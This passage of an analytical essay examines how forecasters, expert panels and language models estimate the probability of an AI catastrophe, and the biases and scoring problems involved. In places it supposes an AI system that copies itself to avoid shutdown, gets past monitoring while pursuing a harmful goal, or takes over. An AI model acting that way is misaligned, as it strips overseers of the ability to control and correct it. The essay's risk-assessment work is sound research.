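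The pseudonymous blogger titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that asking for percentages may also bias answers, pushing them above 1%, because everyday percentages nearly always lie between 1 and 100. titotal also describes "humility bias", using the example of a friend who knows nothing about supervolcanoes. The friend thinks it would be overconfident to rule out an eruption at Yellowstone in the next fifty years, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, which is 700 times lower. titotal concludes that at least one of the two formats, and possibly both, produced answers that are wrong by many orders of magnitude.

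Experts and superforecasters are plausibly less affected than the public. Many experts had settled views on AI before anyone asked, and superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts, handle probabilities routinely. But the effect on the public was nearly six orders of magnitude, so a smaller one could still be large. If the change of format moved the tournament's AI experts by half as many orders of magnitude, their median of 3% for extinction caused by AI would become about 1 in 26,000. The institute had not tested the change of format on either group when Karger gave the interview.

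Knowing the subject well doesn't remove the difficulty either. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes an attempt to get doctors to give probabilities about cancer of the esophagus. The doctors were uncomfortable marking probabilities on a line from 0 to 1, and tended to space their marks in a visually pleasing way. They struggled to picture a hundred patients with given characteristics because the disease is so rare in the Netherlands. Gambles that compared a medical outcome with a lottery took too long and often involved situations the doctors found very hard to imagine.

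### Experiments with known answers

Question formats can be compared on rare events whose frequency is known. In the interview, Karger asks the host, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez first guesses less than 1 in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning is about 1 in 300,000, Rodriguez reasons that stings probably kill more people and settles on 1 in 70,000. The actual figure is about 1 in 50,000, so the comparison with lightning improved the estimate by raising it. Rodriguez could reason from lightning to stings because both are familiar ways to die, but it is much less clear what the lightning figure implies about AI.

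Pavel Atanasov was leading a larger experiment of this type with the institute. Among the first few hundred participants, some ways of asking seemed to give more accurate low-probability forecasts than others, though Karger warned that this might not hold up. When the tournament's first questions later resolved, the institute still listed better methods for such forecasts as forthcoming work.

The institute has since tested AI models. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) paused simulated cities in an open-source version of the game SimCity and replayed each one 1,000 times with different random numbers. The share of replays in which an event occurred gave its probability. The researchers gave 24 models a report on each city and asked them questions, including 940 about events with a probability of at most 5%. These events had an average probability of 1.5%, but the models'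 average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%, and every model would have scored better by answering 5% each time. More capable models overestimated less, and the size of the error depended on details of how the researchers asked.

Part of that error comes from the design. Lee and colleagues chose these questions because the true probabilities were low, and the models couldn't see the full state of the simulation. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster with partial information will, on average, overestimate the probability of events selected for being rare. This selection effect probably doesn't explain all of the error, since eight of the models also did worse than a simple rule that used the average probability of the same event in other cities. The test also covers only moderately small probabilities. In another 826 questions, the event never occurred in 1,000 replays, but by the rule of three,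 that result can't rule out a probability of 3 in 1,000.

### Three hundred questions without an event

Real events can't be rerun to see how often they happen, so checking a forecaster's calibration means collecting the questions to which they gave about the same probability and counting how often the event occurred. By the rule of three, about 300 independent questions must all resolve without an event to show with 95% confidence that the forecaster's "very unlikely" events happen less than 1% of the time. A good forecaster can fail this test by bad luck. If the events really have a probability of 0.1%, at least one of the 300 will happen about a quarter of the time.

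Asking whether AI will kill a tenth of humanity by 2050 gives a single data point, in 2050. Splitting it into one question a year gives about two dozen, but they are far from independent because they all depend on the same technology and the same few companies.

Questions about nearer events are of limited help in checking very small probabilities. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that predicts no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. Such a record hardly distinguishes one small probability from another. Even if 38 independent events all failed to happen, that would favor a forecaster who gave each a 0.01% chance over one who gave each 1% by a ratio of only about 1.5 to 1. The forecasters'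 accuracy on the resolved questions also didn't correlate significantly with their views on long-term risk.

Scoring a long-range forecast early makes matters worse, as Niklas V. (2025) shows in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*. In 2008, seismologists published 30-year earthquake probabilities for California. Each question resolves as soon as the earthquake happens, but if none happens, it stays open until 2038. Until then, anyone who looks only at the resolved questions will see only earthquakes and conclude that the forecasts were too low, even if they were perfect. One of those earthquakes, of magnitude 7.1, struck in 2019 in an area where the forecast probability of a large one was below 10%. A set of AI questions with a deadline of 2050 would show the same bias for the next two decades.

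The usual scoring rule, the Brier score, also hides errors in the tail. It is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If the true probability is 0.01% and a forecaster says 1%, the expected penalty for the error is about 0.0001, too little to notice beside the penalties on ordinary questions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about events with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin flips scores about 0.125 overall, which is worse than the score of about 0.1 for a forecaster who is clueless about the rare events but somewhat better on the coin flips.

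Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend a logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The Brier rule penalizes a forecast of 0.01% when the true probability is 1% as much as a forecast of 1% when the true probability is 0.01%. The logarithmic rule penalizes the first error almost four times as much as the second, and a forecaster who gives zero to something that then happens gets a score of minus infinity, which later forecasts can't offset. For extinction, though, the penalty for an underestimate doesn't deter forecasters, because nobody would be left to impose it.

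### Scoring without outcomes

Karger and colleagues therefore propose reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other people's answers. The organizers randomly divide highly accurate forecasters into two teams, and each team predicts the other's median answer. The organizers can score these predictions within days, even for a question about 2100. Since forecasters can't see the other team's work, their best prediction is supposed to be the answer that careful, well-informed people would reach, which is also their own best estimate of the truth.

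That works only if forecasters expect each other to answer honestly. They could also score well by agreeing on a number in advance, or by all writing an obvious round number without thinking. Karger and colleagues acknowledge both problems and look for rules that would make these strategies impractical, such as keeping the teams apart. They also pair each reciprocal question with an ordinary forecast of the same event, so that the two scores can be compared if the event resolves. The two scores have been highly correlated on short-range questions.

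For very small probabilities, the main weakness is that both teams can make the same error and still score well. Suppose the institute had split its 912 graduates in half and rewarded each half for predicting the other's median. When the survey asked for percentages, both halves might have predicted 5% and scored almost perfectly. When it showed them the list of rare events, both might have predicted 1 in 15 million and scored just as well.

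Karger and colleagues also propose ways to avoid asking people to estimate tiny probabilities. One is to fix the probability and ask for the size of the event, for example what death toll from a given cause a forecaster would consider less than 1% likely, and then less than 0.1%. The answers describe the tail of the forecaster's own distribution, and death tolls are easier to picture than probabilities. But the forecaster still needs an intuitive sense of how unlikely 0.1% is. Karger and colleagues propose teaching this through practice in simulated worlds, much like those that Lee and colleagues later built for AI models. They concede that a century of research has shown such training is hard to transfer from one subject to another.

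## What forecasting panels say about AI catastrophe

Despite these difficulties, researchers have asked several panels to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. The best-known estimates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, which included 169 domain experts and superforecasters. The median probability given for AI causing human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

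Participants argued for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither group persuaded the other much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on questions where they would not soon be proved wrong. As evidence, the paper reports that the people most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. That pattern could also arise without such bias, because someone who fears what AI will do once it is far more capable than people has no particular reason to make unusual forecasts about the next few years.

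The Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a smaller group in April and May 2023. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics spent eight weeks trying to find the source of their disagreement. The worried participants were experts referred by the project's funder and the effective altruism community, and nine of the skeptics were superforecasters. Both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which includes the collapse of civilization as well as extinction. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Because the institute picked people who disagreed strongly, these medians don't show how common either view is.

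Both groups looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. One of the strongest was whether an evaluator such as METR would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. But by the institute's measure, even one of the top questions should close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. Evidence that arrives this decade will therefore probably leave most of the disagreement unresolved.

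Despite their different headline numbers, the two groups gave similar answers to some other questions. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the worried group gave a 40% chance, and the skeptics 30%, to a broader set of bad outcomes that also includes a major fall in population or very low well-being. They differed mainly on timing. The worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450.

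The skeptics also distrusted arguments with many steps. One reader, commenting on the institute's post, defended such arguments, saying that anyone who predicts a break with history needs one. Another replied that long arguments about the future usually turn out wrong, and that failing to persuade proven forecasters is a strong sign that an argument is weak. The second reader has a point, but those forecasters' poor record on AI weakens it.

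### LEAP's forecasts, with and without fast progress

The most recent human forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the source of the 0.3% and 2% quoted at the start. Its 339 experts include highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy researchers (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The experts answer a survey every month, as do groups of superforecasters and members of the public.

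In the ninth survey, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability of an AI catastrophe overall and under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The answers for each scenario are conditional forecasts, meaning probabilities that assume the scenario happens. The table shows the median expert's answers.

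| AI catastrophe by | Overall | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.3% | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 2% | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 5% | 2% | 10% |

Even in the rapid scenario, the median for 2050 is only half the 10% that Hubinger gives for extinction within a decade.

We can check whether these numbers fit together. The overall probability should equal the average of the probabilities under each scenario, weighted by how likely each scenario is. In 2025, as Murphy and colleagues report, the average expert gave the slow scenario 28% and the rapid one 23%, which leaves 49% for a moderate scenario in between. If m is the risk by 2050 under moderate progress, then

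2% = 0.28 × 1% + 0.49 × m + 0.23 × 5%, which gives m ≈ 1.2%

That lies between the slow and rapid figures, as it should. The same calculation gives about 0.1% for 2030 and 4.4% for 2100, so the forecasts pass this consistency check. Medians from a panel don't have to satisfy the formula exactly, though.

They pass only narrowly, however. If the panel now gave the rapid scenario more than about a 25% chance, the overall forecasts for 2030 and 2050 would be too low, because they could hold only if moderate progress were safer than slow progress. The panel may have moved that way. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, experts who answered the same question in 2025 and again in spring 2026 raised their average forecast of AI's impact by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-level scale. Superforecasters raised theirs by about twice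 as much.

A second check is the risk from everything other than AI. The median expert gives a 10% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, and 15% if AI progress is rapid. Subtracting the AI figures leaves about 5% for other causes in both cases. In the slow scenario, experts attribute roughly 30% of the total risk to AI, which also leaves about 5%. So the panel seems to treat AI as adding to a fairly constant background risk. Some forecasters reject this separation because they expect AI to become so involved in wars and pandemics that it would play a part in almost any catastrophe.

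Slowing AI down would not necessarily reduce the risk fivefold, even though the forecasts for slow and rapid progress differ by that much. Rapid progress may be more likely in a world with weak regulation or an arms race, either of which could raise the risk by itself. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) illustrates the general problem with an election. A party may be more likely to win when the economy is already bad, so a forecast that the economy will do badly if the party wins doesn't show that its policies would do any damage.

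### Larger than any extrapolation would give

In the same survey, experts gave a 62% probability to the smaller event described in the first section, one that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the public 35%. The gap between the experts' 62% and their 2% for a catastrophe shows how steeply they think probability falls as severity increases.

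If such events occur independently, a 62% chance of at least one means that the experts expect about one by 2050. A tenth of humanity is about 16 million times as many people as 50. Suppose the sizes of AI disasters followed a power law with a shape parameter ξ of 1.5, about what Cirillo and Taleb found for wars. The chance that an event above the lower threshold killed a tenth of humanity would then be

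(16 million)^(−1/1.5) ≈ 1.6 in 100,000

The probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 would be about 0.0015%, less than a thousandth of the panel's 2%. Reaching 2% would require a ξ of about 4.3, a far heavier tail than anyone has found for wars or epidemics. The gap would be larger if the count included only events with 50 deaths and left out those that were only expensive.

The experts are clearly not extrapolating from ordinary accidents. In their written explanations, they most often expected the smaller events to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks. They may expect a catastrophe to come from something else, such as a system that resists human control, in which case small incidents would be a poor guide to the risk. Many of them may also be reluctant to write a number as small as 0.0015%, which would make the panel's forecasts unreliable. The survey results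 don't show which explanation is right.

### A much higher figure from risk specialists

A larger study appears to contradict LEAP. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk, in a three-round Delphi study between September and November 2025. For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the following five years. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale intangible harm.

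The experts gave AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception, hacking or designing weapons, the highest chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, at 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%). They put deliberate use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0%, and 18 of the 24 risks at 10% or more.

LEAP's experts think that if the smaller event happens, there is a one-in-four chance it happens by 2031. Multiplying that by their 62% probability for the event gives roughly 15% by 2031. Any event that meets the Delphi study's threshold of a million deaths also meets LEAP's threshold of 50, and the financial thresholds are the same. The Delphi study's probability should therefore be lower than LEAP's, if both panels are judging the same kind of harm. But it is higher, even for a single kind of risk and a slightly earlier deadline. The chance that at least one of the 24 risks turns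 catastrophic must be at least as high. Saeri and colleagues rightly warn against combining the figures as if the risks were independent. Doing so would give at least 85% for the 18 highest.

The most important difference may be what counts as one catastrophe. The LEAP question concerns an event, while the Delphi question concerns how severe the harm from a risk will be over five years. After a pilot test, Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. This suggests that an expert could reasonably have counted many small losses together. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the FBI received reports of nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. Five years of losses at that rate would exceed $100 billion without a single large attack, although only some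 of that crime involves AI.

The Delphi study also counts harms that kill nobody and have no price, such as the global collapse of democracy. If AI progress is rapid, LEAP's experts gave about a 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that harms at the same level of their scale may not be equally bad, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to being as bad as 100 million deaths than one million.

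The 21.5% is also conditional on governments and companies taking no new measures against AI risks. If they take practical and cost-effective ones, the figure falls to 12%. LEAP's 15% isn't conditional on either case, so it would naturally fall between the two.

Another difference is that LEAP reports medians and the Delphi study reports means. Suppose that seven of ten experts say 5% and three say 60%. The mean is 21.5%, the same as the Delphi study's published figure, but the median is 5%. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts disagreed most about the extreme outcomes, so the median is probably lower than the mean. They have published their data, so anyone can compute the median.

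The answer format may also have raised the figures. Someone with no idea how to divide 100 points among five levels might put 20 on each, which would give every risk a 20% chance of catastrophe. Even with practical countermeasures, no risk's estimated chance of catastrophe fell below 5%, which is high for a list that includes privacy violations and false information.

Finally, the participants were specialists in AI risk, and some volunteered through a public form. They rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. People often specialize in a risk because it worries them. But specialists may also know things that generalists don't, and Saeri and colleagues chose them because telling 24 technical risks apart requires such knowledge.

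These differences could easily explain the gap, but the published results don't show how much each contributes. The 21.5% is also not an estimate of the chance that AI kills a million people. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournament estimates of the chance of 800 million deaths by 2030 were between 0.01% and 0.35%.

### What the forecasters got wrong about AI

By mid-2025, 38 questions from the 2022 tournament had resolved, including four about AI performance. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to what happened, as reported by the Forecasting Research Institute. The first three rows are tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

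| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off each time. If the four results were independent, they would favor the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1. But all four depend on the same general improvement in AI, so together they may provide little more evidence than a single result, which would favor the experts by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

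The forecasters did not underestimate technological progress in general. They expected cheaper green hydrogen and far more capture of carbon dioxide from the air than the world achieved by 2024. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts in the relevant fields.

In the tournament, short-range accuracy did not correlate with views on long-term risk, so the fact that superforecasters underestimated AI doesn't directly show that their 0.38% estimate for extinction is too low.

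LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) covers a later survey, from August and September 2025, about a harder mathematical goal: solving one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Skeptics argued that such problems require new concepts, which AI could not produce, and that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven in 25 years.

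It took about a year. *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (Daily Baltic, 2026) reports that on September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, after about 10,000 AI agents had worked on it for 88 hours. On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is 17 million lines of computer-checkable code. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several programs.

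Some of LEAP's forecasts were low because the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award, which many forecasters thought nearly ruled out the earlier dates. An event with a 10% probability also happens one time in ten, so one such surprise is weak evidence against a panel. But forecasters made similar errors when the deadline was much closer. Alexander reports that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that just before Alpöge's announcement, forecasts on the website Metaculus still put a proof of the hypothesis in about 2035. He adds that many Metaculus users update their forecasts only occasionally, so they probably expected a proof somewhat earlier.

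The pattern extends beyond mathematics. In April and May 2026, LEAP's median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% reliability. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. Experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

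### How much faster progress should change the risk

LEAP's conditional forecasts offer a way to correct for this bias. If rapid progress were 60% likely instead of 23%, and the other two scenarios kept their relative weights, the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 would rise from 2% to 3.4%. It would be 5% if rapid progress were certain. If the conditional forecasts are taken at face value, even a complete failure to foresee rapid progress would have made the panel's estimate for 2050 too low by a factor of only 2.5.

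Biology experts have given estimates of a similar size. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts gave a median estimate of 0.3% for the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths. Their median estimate rose to 1.5% when they assumed that language models had acquired certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

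A factor of five is much smaller than the disagreement in the 2023 collaboration, where the worried group's estimate was about 170 times the skeptics'. Both groups already agreed that AI would very probably outperform people at most work by 2100. Learning that this will happen sooner would not settle whether such systems develop dangerous goals or whether society responds in time.

Still, the correction could be too small for the skeptics. They put a 30% chance on some very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, and kept their estimate for this century low partly because they expected change to be slow. If events they expected around 2450 happen before 2100, part of that 30% should move into this century. How much is unclear, because the 30% includes outcomes much milder than an existential catastrophe.

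The conditional forecasts also have two weaknesses. Most of LEAP's experts considered rapid progress unlikely when they estimated its dangers, so they may have thought about it less carefully than about the future they expected. The rapid scenario describes AI in 2030 that can at least match the best humans, but it includes little about how far AI might surpass them by 2050, which is the development the worried group fears most.

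### Asking language models instead

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), in which four leading language models estimate the same kinds of risk. On September 10, 2026, the models were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. Their median probability of an AI catastrophe was 0.01% within twelve months, 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. Their estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, and the median was three times the median of LEAP's experts.

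The case for taking these numbers seriously is that language models now forecast ordinary events very well. In July 2026, one matched superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) found that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by a small margin that could easily have been chance.

Their record on questions like these is less reassuring. They underestimate AI progress, as people do. Mowshowitz describes a case in which Claude, asked for the chance that the Riemann hypothesis would be proved within a 40-day window, answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. But the models in the simulated cities of the previous section greatly overestimated the probability of rare events. An AI catastrophe is both a rare event and a possible result of AI progress, so the two biases would push the estimate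 in opposite directions, and we don't know which is larger.

Four models also provide much less evidence than four independent forecasters. They learned from overlapping collections of text, which include people's opinions about AI risk. For AIRO, each model also searches the web before answering, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) explains, so it may well find LEAP's published forecasts. If each model's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

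σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/4]

With ρ = 0.8, the variance of the four models' average error is 0.85σ², compared with 0.25σ² if their errors were independent. The four models would then be worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, and adding a hundred more would barely help. The real correlation may differ, but agreement between the models and experts whose published forecasts they had access to would still be weak confirmation. Withholding those forecasts would show how much the models depend on them.

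AIRO's figures are also less consistent with each other than LEAP's. The median probability of a catastrophe from any cause is 0.04% within twelve months and 1.1% by the end of 2030. Subtracting the AI figures leaves 0.03% in the first year for nuclear war, pandemics and everything else, but about 0.18% a year for the rest of the decade. It's hard to see why risks unrelated to AI would become six times larger after a year. Subtracting medians is only approximate, but a discrepancy this large suggests that the models estimate the probability for each deadline separately, without keeping the estimates consistent.

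An ensemble is more useful for tracking changes. AIRO runs every week and covers many outcomes and dates, a workload that would exhaust a human panel. It also produces conditional forecasts. Under the assumption that AI capabilities six months later would be at the 75th percentile of each model's own forecast, the estimated probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. Conditional forecasts may be among AIRO's least reliable outputs. Alexander reports that the institute found about a year ago that language models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to thought the models had probably improved since then but were still worse at such questions than the best superforecasters.

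## Building a probability from scenarios

A forecaster can put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2% without saying how it would happen. Probabilistic risk assessment, a method best known from spacecraft and nuclear reactors, requires analysts to list the pathways that could lead to the disaster and split each one into steps. They estimate the probability of each step given the earlier steps, multiply the estimates along each pathway, and combine the results into a total probability. They can build a pathway forwards from a first failure, which gives an event tree, or backwards from the disaster to its possible causes, which gives a fault tree.

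### A pathway with four steps

The table follows one pathway to an AI catastrophe, with invented numbers. In the second column, the analyst estimates each step as if the steps were unrelated. The third column allows for a cause they share.

| Step | Steps treated as independent | Steps with a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| A company builds a system able to cause a catastrophe | 50% | 50% |
| The system has a goal that would lead it to do so | 20% | 20% |
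| It gets past monitoring | 20% | 40% |
| Nobody stops it before a tenth of humanity dies | 10% | 27.5% |
| All four | 0.2% | 1.1% |

The shared cause is a race between companies so intense that everyone cuts corners, which has a 20% chance. In a race, the last three steps have probabilities of 60%, 60% and 30%. Otherwise they have probabilities of 10%, 10% and 5%. Averaged over both cases, weighted by their chances, the probabilities are 20%, 20% and 10%, as in the second column. But if a company has built a system with a harmful goal, the chance that there is a race rises from 20% to 60%, which makes the system more likely to get past monitoring. If the system does get past monitoring, the chance of a race rises to 90%. The total is more than five times what the analyst got by assuming independence.

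If we know nothing about how the steps are related, we can infer very little from separate estimates of their probabilities. The chance that all four happen can't exceed the chance of the least likely one, which is 10%, but it could be as low as zero.

A missing pathway can matter just as much. Suppose the analyst also lists an AI-assisted pandemic, with a probability of 1%. If the two pathways are independent, the total is

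1 − (1 − 0.011) × (1 − 0.01) ≈ 2.1%

If a third pathway that nobody has thought of has a 2% probability, the true total is about 4%, and studying the first two more carefully would not reveal the error.

### Adapting the method to AI

An engineer can assess a power grid from the failure rates of its transformers and breakers, but AI systems have no such parts and can fail in ways their designers never imagined. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) compares assessing them to modeling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running.

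Assessors therefore work through a taxonomy of what a system can do, what specialist knowledge, tools and access it has, and which parts of society it could affect. They imagine each item at its highest plausible level, with everything else unchanged, and ask what harm becomes possible. They consider harm from mistakes as well as harm from a system that is very good at something dangerous. Then they write scenarios and place each in a band of likelihood. The top band runs from even odds to 1 in 10, and the bottom one starts at 1 in a trillion.

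Broad probability bands avoid false precision, but the range of uncertainty widens as the probabilities are multiplied. If an assessor knows only that each of three steps has a probability between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, the product could be anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million.

The framework's summary also reports the highest risk level among the scenarios instead of adding them up. Wisakanto and colleagues do this so that mild scenarios don't dilute the worst ones, which is sensible for setting priorities but doesn't give a total. If fifty independent scenarios each had a probability of 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one occurring would be about 5%, while the highest individual probability would still be 1 in 1,000.

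### From benchmark scores to cyber damage

SaferAI, an organization that works on AI risk management, has used the method to produce numbers. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out the general approach, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply it to nine kinds of cyberattack. One of the nine is ransomware against small companies, in which attackers lock or steal a company's data and demand payment. Its basic structure is

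expected damage per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

Because the formula multiplies its four factors, expected damage would increase about fivefold if AI raised each one by half.

The probability of success is itself the product of the probabilities of each step in the attack. The steps come from a public catalogue of hackers' tactics. Experts estimate each step's probability assuming that the previous step succeeded and that the attacker has AI of a certain skill. The measure of skill is the hardest task the AI can complete on one of the benchmarks Cybench, a set of 40 hacking-competition puzzles, or BountyBench, which uses 40 real software vulnerabilities. Once the experts have linked tasks to probabilities, anyone can use a new model's score to estimate risk without convening another panel.

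That link depends entirely on judgment. Nine cybersecurity experts used the IDEA protocol to estimate how much AI would help in the model of ransomware attacks on small companies. With ten factors and five levels of AI skill, each expert had to give 50 estimates with ranges and reasons. This took so much work that human experts estimated AI's effect for only that one model. For the other eight, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five invented experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

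In seven of the nine models, expected damage was higher with the best AI available in autumn 2025 than without AI. The increase was largest for phishing by amateurs. AI that could do every task on the benchmarks raised the estimates further.

The estimate fell for ransomware against large companies and for espionage by leading states. The simulated experts thought that the AI of the time would hinder such skilled attackers. Murray and colleagues found a second cause, unrelated to the attackers. The estimates without AI had wide, lopsided ranges, and the simulated experts often replaced them with narrower, more symmetrical ones. This removed some of the highest values and so lowered the average.

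In the ransomware model for small companies, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because the factors multiply, the increase in total risk calculated from the human estimates could be more than ten times as large. The human estimates also had a heavier tail, which grew heavier as the AI became more capable, while the simulated estimates showed no such pattern. The other eight models may therefore understate both the risk and the uncertainty. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

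Even perfect estimates of this kind would not describe a worst case. Murray and colleagues explain that their distributions show uncertainty about the average annual harm. An attack that does $1 billion of damage every year and one that does $100 billion once a century have the same average, so an expert who was certain of that average would give the same answer for both. Murray and colleagues expect damage per attack to have a heavy tail and say that modeling such tails separately would probably make the estimates more accurate. They also say that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that harm exceeds a certain amount. The curve they fit to each expert's damage estimate also gives zero probability to damage above a maximum.

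### When every step is uncertain

Multiplying several uncertain probabilities has an odd effect. Suppose a catastrophe requires four steps, and an analyst thinks each step's probability is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. A simulation picks one of the two values for each step, multiplies the four, and repeats this many times. There are sixteen equally likely combinations.

| Steps with a 10% probability | Worlds out of 16 | Risk of catastrophe |
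|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 66% |
| one | 4 | 7% |
| two | 6 | 0.8% |
| three | 4 | 0.09% |
| four | 1 | 0.01% |

In eleven of the sixteen worlds, the risk is below 1%. One step with a low probability greatly reduces the product, and a step with a high probability can't make up for it because no probability exceeds 100%. With more steps, or with uncertainty that spans several orders of magnitude, low-risk worlds become even more common and the few dangerous ones stand out more.

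The effect appears in a well-known estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who split the path to an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI into six steps. The first is that the necessary systems become feasible, and the last is that a takeover destroys humanity's potential. Multiplying his estimates for the steps gives about 5% by 2070. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* adds increasing uncertainty to each step, and the median result falls from 5% to about 0.75%.

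If the inputs are right, such results imply that we probably live in a low-risk world. Some people wrongly infer from this that the usual estimates of AI risk are too high. In the example with sixteen worlds, the average risk is 6.25%, exactly what the analyst would get by giving each step a 50% chance and multiplying. Among 1,600 civilizations spread evenly over the sixteen worlds, about 100 would suffer a catastrophe, 66 of them in the most dangerous world. A government deciding whether to pay for a precaution should use the 6.25%, even though the risk in its own world is probably much lower.

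*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* makes this argument with a standard identity for two uncertain quantities x and y:

average of xy = (average of x) × (average of y) + covariance of x and y

The covariance measures how much x and y tend to be high or low together. If it is zero, greater uncertainty doesn't change the average of the product as long as the averages of x and y stay the same. The median falls, but a few very high values keep the average from falling too.

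Some questions depend on the lower part of the distribution. The same article discusses a paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why we see no alien civilizations. They multiplied uncertain factors to estimate how many civilizations the galaxy contains, and greater uncertainty made it much more likely that there are no others. That conclusion is sound because they asked how often the number falls below one. The chance of an AI catastrophe is an average over possible worlds, so the same reasoning doesn't reduce it.

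The spread is still useful to someone who can learn more before acting. If research showed that the first step in the example had a probability of 10%, the overall risk would fall to 1.25%, whereas a probability of 90% would raise it to 11.25%. An expensive precaution might be worthwhile in only one of those cases.

### Correlated answers and the choice of structure

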